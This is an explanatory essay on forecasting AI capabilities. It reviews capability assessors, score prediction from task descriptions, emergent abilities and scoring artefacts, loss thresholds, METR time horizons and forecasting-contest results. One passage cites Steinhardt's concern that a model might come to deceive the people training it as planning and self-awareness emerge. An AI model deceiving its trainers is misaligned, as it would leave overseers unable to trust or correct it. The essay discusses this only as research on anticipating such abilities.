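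Still, the assessors put one pair in four in the wrong order on an unfamiliar benchmark, up from about one in six on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra errors to gaps in their collection, which lacks many combinations of demands and has too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. They suggest that better coverage could make the assessors as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, which is plausible but which they have not shown.

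The left-out benchmarks were also fairly similar to the rest of the collection, since all of them consist of text questions with definite answers. The researchers excluded tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, and dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders could not agree with confidence on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. I expect the AUROC would be below 0.75 on tasks such as a negotiation or a month of software development.

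### A worked example

Suppose a music publisher wants to know how well two hypothetical models, Plover and Wren, would translate German songs into English, a task nobody has tested any model on. A rater scores the task's demands as 3 for verbal comprehension, 3 for verbal expression and 2 for knowledge of the humanities. The margin on each is the model's ability minus the task's demand.

| Demand | Task | Plover's ability | Plover's margin | Wren's ability | Wren's margin |
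|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Verbal expression | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Humanities | 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

A trained assessor would weigh all the demands together, but a simpler rule is enough here. Take each model's smallest margin, m, and predict a success rate of

1 / (1 + exp(−1.5m))

A margin of zero gives 50%, which matches the definition of ability. The 1.5 is an invented value for how quickly success rises with the margin. Plover's smallest margin is 1.0, so the formula predicts that it will translate 82% of the songs acceptably. Wren's is −0.4, which gives 35%, so the publisher chooses Plover. The table shows that Wren understands the songs well enough but writes less well, which accounts for the difference.

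Now suppose the translations must be singable, so the stressed syllables must fall on the strong beats of the tune. This takes a sense of how words sound, which none of the 18 scales covers. If a scale did cover it, the task might rate a 3, with Plover's ability at 1.0 and Wren's at 3.8. Plover's smallest margin would be −2.0 and its success rate 5%. Wren's success rate would still be 35%, because its smallest margin would still be on writing.

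Because the scale is missing, the forecast remains 82% for Plover and 35% for Wren. A careful rater might notice that the task has become harder and raise its verbal expression rating to 4. That would lower the predictions to 50% and 11%, but Plover would still look like the better choice.

Nothing in the forecast would alert the publisher to the mistake. The ratings of 3, 3 and 2 are ordinary, so they don't show that the task is unusual. The assessor's good record on earlier questions is no evidence against such a mistake if none of those questions depended on the sound of words. A demand profile also doesn't show that a scale is missing, whereas a score matrix shows an untested task as an empty column.

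A missing scale can also make a forecast too low. The first section described a hypothetical language model that learned to spot biological threats from genomes in its training data. A rater who imagines a biologist doing this task might rate it as needing very high levels of scientific knowledge and logical reasoning. A model with modest abilities on both scales could still succeed by recognising patterns in the sequences, but the forecast would wrongly predict failure.

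### Can a fixed list anticipate new abilities?

This method can miss capabilities because it depends on a list that people wrote. Zhou and colleagues adapted their general capabilities from earlier lists based on human psychology, research on animal cognition and existing AI tests. They also require that people can understand each capability well enough to describe its levels in plain language. Such a list is unlikely to include an ability that has no counterpart in people or animals and that nobody has noticed in a machine. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "all taxonomies are culture-laden".

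Their main reply is that they count two capabilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a high level of one but not the other, even if existing models tend to be good or bad at both. The list can therefore include scales that don't yet distinguish between models. They give reasoning as an example. Until 2024, most models did not work through problems at length before answering, and the reasoning scales might not have distinguished between them very well. Those scales became much more informative when reasoning models arrived. A list based only on the differences among earlier models could have missed the change.

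This is a good argument for a broad list. But people had been testing reasoning for more than a century, so it was easy to include in advance. The example doesn't show that the same approach would catch an ability nobody had thought of.

Zhou and colleagues accept that they may have missed capabilities that will matter later, so they label the list version 1.0 and invite other researchers to extend it. The gaps they already know of include navigation, images, robotics and *propensities*, which are how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do. Each ability has its own scale, so adding new scales or higher levels should not change the existing measurements. Additions would make the method more useful, but somebody has to recognise an ability before adding a scale for it.

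A new scale also needs questions that test the ability it covers. Most of the benchmarks in the collection have a rating of 0 for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning, so the evidence about those two abilities comes from relatively few questions. Other researchers who adopt the scales can also inherit their gaps. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales in a method for choosing small sets of test questions. If no scale covers an ability, the method has no rating to show whether the chosen questions test it.

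### Predicting from a written description

A plain-language description of a task can include more than a fixed list of demands. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied whether a language model can predict a benchmark score from such a description, without seeing any of the questions. They took results from published papers and had a language model describe each experiment's task, data source, scoring method and prompts. The descriptions leave out the scores and dataset names. The first version of the collection has 767 descriptions covering 528 datasets.

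In an example from that version, GPT-4.1 had to choose between two kinds of numerical method for solving differential equations. The equations looked as if they needed one kind, but simplifying them showed that the other was correct. The predictor forecast a score of 32%, on the grounds that superficial changes often hurt models' performance in mathematics and that the prompt gave no guidance. The actual score was 21.7%. Both figures are below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so the forecast was right that the questions would mislead the model.

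GPT-5 was the best predictor, with a mean error of 14.7 points from the description alone and 14.0 when it could search the scientific literature. In the first version of the study, no other predictor did meaningfully better than guessing the average of all the scores. Search did not help the open-source model Qwen3-32B, which searched less often and whose error rose from 19.6 to 20.8 points.

With an error of 14 points, GPT-5's predictions are too imprecise to decide between two similar models. But their correlation with the real scores was about 0.7, so they could often distinguish an easy benchmark from a hard one. A test designer could use them to drop a proposed test that current models would probably ace.

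GPT-5 also reported its confidence in each prediction, and the errors tended to be smaller when its confidence was higher. For scores that measure plain accuracy, the mean error fell as low as 8.7 points among its most confident predictions. The first version of the paper described this confidence as well calibrated, but the revised version says the results don't establish that. The results show that the confidence helps to sort better predictions from worse ones. Calibration would also require predictions made with 80% confidence to be right about 80% of the time.

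### Ruling out remembered results

A language model might remember the published score. Removing names and numbers makes this harder, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly replaced the names of models and benchmarks with neutral labels. Park and colleagues also had to control the literature search. An audit found that GPT-5's built-in web search, which they tried first, made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a search tool that blocks the source papers.

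For their most convincing check, they collected 79 results from 52 new papers and made the predictions before outside search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 with web search had a mean error of 14.1 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. They excluded any prediction for which it had found the paper. They also had it predict its own average error in their study before the study was searchable. It predicted 16.0 points, and the actual error was 14.7. Memory can't explain most of this accuracy, although Park and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out indirect leaks, such as earlier discussions of the same benchmark.

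### Where descriptions mislead

Park and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's predictions change sensibly when a task changes by rewriting 50 task descriptions with 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 answer options. In all 50 cases, the predicted scores tended to fall as the number of options grew, by an average of 15.6 points. Nobody ran the altered tests, so it is unclear whether the real scores would have fallen by as much.

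They also went through the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In 34 cases, GPT-5's prediction was too close to the score that guessing would give. In 32, it underestimated how much small mistakes add up over several steps. In another 22, it predicted as if a model's general ability would carry over equally well to a different kind of task.

The study's conditions were also fairly favourable. Park and colleagues wrote the descriptions from finished papers, which usually contain more detail than an early plan for a test. In the revised version, they predicted scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which many published papers had already examined. A forecaster with a new model and a rough idea for a task would have less information.

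For the German songs, a description could mention that the translations have to fit the tune, and a language model might predict that this makes the task harder. But it would need evidence of how well each model handles the sound of words to choose Wren over Plover. If nobody has tested that, a literature search won't find that evidence, and a predictor that relies on general ability would probably still choose Plover.

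## Forecasting an ability that current models lack

Demand ratings and written descriptions help to predict how an existing model will do on a new task. Forecasters usually predict the scores of a model that nobody has trained yet by extending a trend, since scores tend to rise as developers use more computing power. This works fairly well for an average over many tasks but less well for a single task. If every current model fails the task, there is no trend to extend.

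### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with training compute that spans five orders of magnitude. The researchers estimated each model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, the difficult part of a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, from loss. They fitted the curve on the weaker models and checked it on the stronger ones. Predictions across a tenfold increase in compute had a mean error of 6 points.

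The error varied much more across individual BIG-Bench tasks. It was below 10% for over half of them but far higher for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. An average can rise smoothly even if no single task does. If each of 100 tasks jumped from 0% to 100% at a different model size, the average would climb one point at a time, but it wouldn't show which task would jump next.

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 LessWrong post, found that tasks on which models had improved quickly mostly didn't keep improving quickly. In Google's PaLM family, the gain on a task between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) explained only 4% of the variation in the gain between 62 billion and 540 billion. Results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models were similar.

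The title overstates the evidence. If the scores were pure noise, the correlation between the two gains would be about −0.5, because a lucky score for the middle model raises the first gain and lowers the second. One commenter pointed out that a correlation near zero therefore suggests some real persistence, just enough to cancel this effect. Another objected that a few models are a very small sample, however many tasks they attempt. Using many more models, Epoch AI predicted performance on individual tasks significantly better than a per-task average did. The gain between two models is therefore a poor guide to the next gain, but results from a longer series of models help somewhat.

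A longer series of models helps only if some of them have made progress. Epoch AI's researchers warn that a steep rise is hard to predict from data on weak models alone.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

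A better example for forecasters is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers studied the failure and suspected that the model did badly because it read text in only one direction. They suggested training a model that reads in both. But Google's PaLM also read in one direction, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance, so GPT-3's developers had apparently misdiagnosed the failure.

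The model size at which an ability appears depends partly on how the model is trained. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt. But training models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. Wei and colleagues also expect better training data to lower the threshold.

### How scoring can create a jump

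Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a task takes ten steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
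| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

When a model improves steadily on each step, its success on the whole task can seem to appear suddenly. Raising the success rate on each step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises success on the task from about 11% to about 60%. The same increase from 0.50 to 0.65 raises it only from 0.1% to 1.3%, and a model at 0.50 would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

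Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a list from BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule.

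This account is convincing for long arithmetic answers, but less so for multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick a letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. That score can rise by any small amount, but the curve still stayed flat before turning upwards.

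They also tried the Brier score, an error measure that adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. It improved before the turning point, but the early models still did no better than a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%, which scores 0.75. They had only become less confident in their wrong answers. A smoothly improving score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting better at the task.

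Partial credit may also be irrelevant to the person who wants the forecast. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and nine correct digits of a ten-digit code don't open a lock. For someone who needs the whole task done, the jump is real even if the individual steps improve gradually. Fitting a smooth curve to finished models also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the turning point beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already found that models' loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved while their scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

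Researchers still disagree about how many jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores, but reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measures.

### Asking the same question 100,000 times

If a weak model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts, a forecaster can measure that success rate by having the model make enough attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) have a model answer the same question until it gets one or two answers right or has made about 100,000 attempts. They estimate the success rate by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts.

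They then fit a curve to these tiny rates. A model's loss on each word of a correct answer should fall as a power of its size, and the probability of producing the whole answer is the exponential of minus the total loss. For a model with N parameters this gives

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants to be fitted. They fitted them on models from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data.

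| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji), second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% in the paper's abstract is the best of the four results. The others are still good for such small numbers, but the forecasts cover only a small increase in scale. The target model was 1.6 times as large as the largest one used for fitting, which works out to about 2.6 times the training compute.

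Hu and colleagues tested the formula on eight tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately odd patterns. On five of them, success rose faster and faster compared with the formula. On the other three, the smallest models failed every attempt, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the shape of the curve. They also proved that a task having many steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the model's success, so the whole task should improve more slowly than the formula predicts.

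They guess that a large model contains several mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves quickly with size and eventually overtakes the others. They call their test of this superficial. If the guess is right, a forecast from small models can fail however precise the measurements are, because small models use a different mechanism from large ones.

The method needs a way to check each answer automatically. It also needs questions that are nearly impossible to get right by guessing, so it doesn't work for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.

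### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tune weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and observe how much of this help they need to do better than guessing. Fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a lower level of general ability than models given only a prompt, and more examples lower that level further.

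The researchers took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned each on different amounts of data and fitted a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. For D fine-tuning examples, the researchers set E = k(log D)^a + C and fitted k, a and C to the results. To predict the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

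They tested this on four benchmarks that OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had already begun to solve. All four predictions of E were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value. They also left out the better small models to measure how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could have made it using a model trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first one to show the ability. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 on the other two. The GSM8K ratio overstates how early they could forecast by a little, since a forecast made with slightly more compute failed.

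Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. They predicted that the ability would probably appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 of that size.

By comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim to have predicted task performance across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but smaller models already had some success on those tasks. Fine-tuning also requires training examples, which may not exist for a truly new task, and it may help less when a task combines many skills. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development.

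### Thresholds in training loss

Du and colleagues trained over 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 11%. Models with the same loss had similar scores, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time.

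Developers can predict loss well before training, so once they know the loss threshold for an ability, they can estimate when the next model in the series will reach it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by watching models cross it, so the study doesn't demonstrate any advance warning. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that similar thresholds for advanced reasoning or strategic planning could warn developers before a dangerous ability appears, but someone would have to find those thresholds before models reach them.

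A threshold from one developer's models is also at best a rough guide to another's, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Measuring every model's loss on the same passages only partly solves this. Snell and colleagues did so for two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, and the second version still began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss.

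### Newer tests

Developers can also look for warning signs inside a model during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points, and forecast when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, a model with this ability that has read "Anna Karenina" earlier in a text predicts "Karenina" the next time it reads "Anna". A component that looks back at the previous token has to form first. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

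This sign can give false alarms. Howe devised an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful for reasons other than induction, then blocked the models from acquiring induction. The component that looks at the previous token formed anyway, giving a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that also considered the rest of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the idea that a lack of particular components delays an ability. Learned attention patterns control which parts of a text a model draws on, and copying them into an earlier version of the same model made the ability appear early. The paper also found that when an ability appears varies with the model's random starting point, although larger models acquire it sooner and more often on average. A forecast from size alone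 should therefore be a probability, because two models with the same design and data can acquire the ability at different times.

The broadest check on this curve-fitting is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reanalyzes two existing collections of models and concludes that performance on a given task usually doesn't scale predictably. Some scores jump, some fall as models grow, and others have no trend. Changing the training data, or even the text used to measure loss, can change the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that better methods might help, and the two collections may share a bias. For now, a forecaster should check that a curve has worked for the same task and series of models before relying on it.

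### Naming an ability before it appears

Each of these methods requires someone to name the task first, and Howe's also requires understanding how the ability works. Related tasks that models can already do may provide further clues, but only about a task that someone has thought of.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggests a way to come up with candidate abilities in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. Larger models trained on more data reliably reach a lower loss, so a forecaster should ask which abilities would help lower it. Induction would help because names and phrases recur in most texts.

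Steinhardt's question can also point to abilities that no test covers. In the earlier example of translating German songs, the forecast failed because no scale measured a sense of how words sound. Training data contain many poems and lyrics, and a model that has learned rhyme and stress will predict their next words better. So a forecaster who asked the question might well have thought to test for a sense of sound.

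The question doesn't help much in predicting when a model will learn an ability. Suppose lyrics make up a thousandth of the training text and a sense of sound lowers the loss on them by a tenth. The total loss would fall by only 0.01%, so a model might learn many other things first, or never learn this one. Training may also be unable to find a procedure that would predict text better, even if the procedure is easy to describe. And since developers now also train models by rewarding successful answers, a forecaster should also ask what would earn more reward.

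Another of Steinhardt's posts, *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, suggests also asking which abilities are weak now but would matter a great deal if they became strong. He had found it hard to believe that a model might deceive the people training it, partly because models were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own situation. He came to give these weaknesses less weight, because emergence means that both abilities could easily appear later. Word in Context supports him, since a failure that experts had blamed on the models' design went away as models got larger. But this example was picked out afterwards, and so was induction. A fair test would use a dated list of predicted abilities and count the ones that never appeared as misses.

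### Do models only extend their training data?

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, expect less from scale. They argue that language models solve tasks by extrapolating from patterns in their training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. On this view, emergent abilities appear because larger models are better at using the examples or instructions in a prompt, and advanced reasoning does not develop on its own.

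Models can do more than repeat their training data. When told that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, models could interpret the phrase in new sentences, although it can't have been in their training data. But models do worse when a familiar task takes an unfamiliar form. For example, they are worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, though still better than chance. They also continue repeated patterns less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data.

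Some of the other evidence is now weak. Bonial and colleagues cite a test in which children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 at spotting a social blunder and the best models scored 0.4, but those models were versions of Flan-T5, which is far behind current systems. More recently, GPT-6 Astra did well on the deliberately unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This doesn't directly refute their claim, which covers only models that work with text alone and excludes agents and models with tools. But the exclusion matters for forecasting, because many of the abilities that worry governments, such as breaking into a network, involve agents with tools.

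They say it would count against them if a model kept applying its knowledge to new problems after testers had ruled out any help from patterns in the training data. That is hard to rule out when the training data is unpublished. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out the opposite problem, that people who claim emergence assume the model isn't relying on memorised data or other shortcuts. Without the data, the two sides can keep disagreeing about whether any success is a new ability or comes from a pattern nobody has found.

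Forecasters should expect surprises even if Bonial and colleagues are right. The hypothetical model that spots biological threats would be extrapolating from the genomes in its training data, but it would still surprise anyone who had seen only its test scores. On either view, forecasters have reason to study the training data as well as the scores. The two views differ most over abilities such as long-term planning, if the training data contain few good examples to follow. One way to test the views would be to give a series of increasingly large models the same sums in base 10 and base 9, without training them on base 9. If the gap in accuracy stayed wide as the models grew, that would support Bonial and colleagues, and if it closed, that would strengthen Steinhardt's warning about weak abilities.

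## Whether forecasts systematically miss unfamiliar abilities

People who study AI risk often say that new abilities surprise forecasters. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect". This could mean that forecasts get less accurate as the task or model becomes less familiar. It could also mean that the errors lean in one direction, with abilities tending to arrive earlier or stronger than forecast. Or forecasters may miss some abilities entirely because nobody asks about them.

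Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A weather forecaster who moves to an unfamiliar country will probably make larger errors, but she may overestimate rain as often as she underestimates it. She could also forecast rain very accurately and never think to forecast a sandstorm.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar models and tasks

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested how the accuracy of predictions changes as they get further from the data. They used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. Each result includes the model's family and size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. They trained several kinds of program on some of the results to predict the others. A small neural network held up best as the predictions got harder.

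They measured accuracy by R², which compares the predictor's errors with the errors from always guessing the average score:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)²

A perfect predictor gets 1, and guessing the average gets 0.

| Results to predict | R² | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| Every result for certain pairs of a family and a task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
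| Every result for a group of families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

Results held out at random are easy to predict because the program's training data often includes the same model's result on the same task with one more or one fewer worked example. Ye and colleagues also held out all the results for groups of model families on groups of tasks. The program then had data on those families only from other tasks, and on those tasks only from other families, which is similar to what BenchPress has when it fills an empty cell. Accuracy was lower in this test, but not by much.

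Predicting a larger model was much harder. The predictions were worse for PaLM than for GPT-3, probably because PaLM was the largest model in the data, with 540 billion parameters. The largest model from any other family has 280 billion. The next PaLM down has only 62 billion, so the program had little data on how the family improves with size. The predictions improved a lot when the program also learned from a tenth of the target model's results, with R² rising to 0.88 for GPT-3 and 0.68 for PaLM.

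None of these tests involved an unfamiliar task, since the program's training data always included the task with some other model or prompt. Ye and colleagues also dropped every task on which all the models scored zero. That was reasonable for their purposes, since a predictor can't learn anything from a score that never changes, but a new ability would show up on exactly those tasks. We can therefore learn from the study about unfamiliar models and unfamiliar pairings of model and task, but very little from the 0.95 about new kinds of ability.

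The same limit applies to the paper's result on emergent abilities. The program predicted emergent tasks almost as well as others, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. One of its five most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic on which models are known to improve suddenly. Ye and colleagues think the program's training data already included the jump in other models, or in the same model with a different number of examples, and that the program extrapolated from those results. They expect that predicting a jump from a description of the task would still be difficult. The program's predictions can therefore help someone choose a model, but they don't help predict the first jump.

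Forecasts also depend on which tasks a forecaster starts from. Ye and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that could predict a new model family's scores on all the others. The 24 tasks in BIG-bench Hard, a popular set of difficult tasks, predicted those scores no better than random sets of 16 tasks or a set of eight that they found by searching. Varied sets of tasks gave better predictions. In one comparison, the scores predicted from BIG-bench Hard made a small Google model look better than a small GPT-3 model, although the GPT-3 model actually did better on 30% of tasks and worse on 14%.

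Forecasts can become less accurate even when the test is familiar and the new model has answered some of its questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 questions and other models' full results. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. One trial predicted the scores of randomly chosen models. The other used the weaker half of the models to predict the top 30%, because a developer with a new model usually has only weaker ones to compare it with.

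| Method, using 50 questions | Average error, models chosen at random | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random-Search-Learn (regression on other models' results) | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| AIPW | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The regression had the lowest error of the 11 methods when the new models were similar to the ones it was fitted on, but nearly three times the error of a plain average when the new models were stronger. It learns which answers go with a high overall score among the weaker models, and that pattern may not hold for stronger ones. Asking more questions barely helped. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

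AIPW, short for *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, uses other models' results more cautiously. It predicts the new model's answers to every question, then checks those predictions against the questions that the model has really answered. For a benchmark of N questions, of which the model has answered n, the formula is

estimate = measured average + ((N − n) / N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the answered questions)

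Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% of them right. The predicted average is 62% on those 50 questions and 65% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than the rest. The AIPW estimate therefore adds 0.95 × 3 points to the observed 60%, giving about 63%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the trial with stronger models, though usually by a small margin.

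*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern on seven datasets, where the plain average again beat every method except AIPW. Zhang and colleagues also found that most methods made larger errors on models that succeeded and failed on different questions than earlier models did. So a forecaster who suspects a new model is unusual should give more weight to its own answers and less to earlier models' results.

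There is less evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues' assessors became less accurate on new benchmarks, but those benchmarks all consisted of text questions with definite answers. A measure that applies to many kinds of work helps show what happens when the tasks differ more.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. One of the short tasks is picking out a certain type of file, which takes three seconds, and one of the long ones is speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured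 in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting the formula

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On these tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 110 minutes should then complete about 65% of 55-minute tasks and 35% of 220-minute ones.

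The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined measurements on a revised set of tasks with the original figures for the oldest models, and found a doubling time of 196 days. Few trends in AI are this regular, but almost all the tasks involve software or research, so a forecaster needs to know whether the trend applies to other work.

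METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine other benchmarks. For software, science questions and competition mathematics, the horizons were between 50 and just over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. For tasks done by operating a computer through its screen, such as changing a setting in a program, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

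These comparisons are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume that β was the same as on its own tasks, and some of the task lengths are estimates. But the difference between software and computer use is much too large for these approximations to matter. In mid-2025, a forecast that models could handle an hour-long computer-use task because they could handle an hour of programming would have been badly wrong.

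The cause may have been a specific problem, inaccurate mouse clicks. The makers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, found that these accounted for 75% of the failures they examined. Programming doesn't require a model to click a small button on a screen, so programming results would not have revealed the problem. METR said at the time that it didn't know whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Performance on OSWorld caught up quickly. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% and people about 73%. By the end of 2025, the best system had reached 72.6%.

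For some tasks, human working time barely predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found that models did only slightly worse on questions about hour-long videos than on questions about short clips. Even within software, the price paid for a freelance job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that keeps changing. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that take people equally long, but improved at a similar rate on both.

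Forecasts can also be too low. Epoch AI notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A forecaster who applied the horizon measured on software tasks to that task would have greatly underestimated the models.

There is good evidence that forecasts get worse for unfamiliar models, especially stronger ones. There is also evidence that they get worse for unfamiliar tasks, but it comes from tasks that somebody had already turned into a benchmark.

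### Do forecasts tend to be too low?

The best-known failure was in a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. According to his later post *AI forecasting two years in*, forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7% at the time. They expected the best score to reach 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years early.

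On MMLU, a test of broad academic knowledge, the forecast for 2022 was 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasters had guessed too low and been overconfident. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which involved images and video. One of these tested whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering, and progress on it was slower than they expected.

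Later forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Some of the progress had already happened when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so the table shows the best scores before and after the announcement where both are available.

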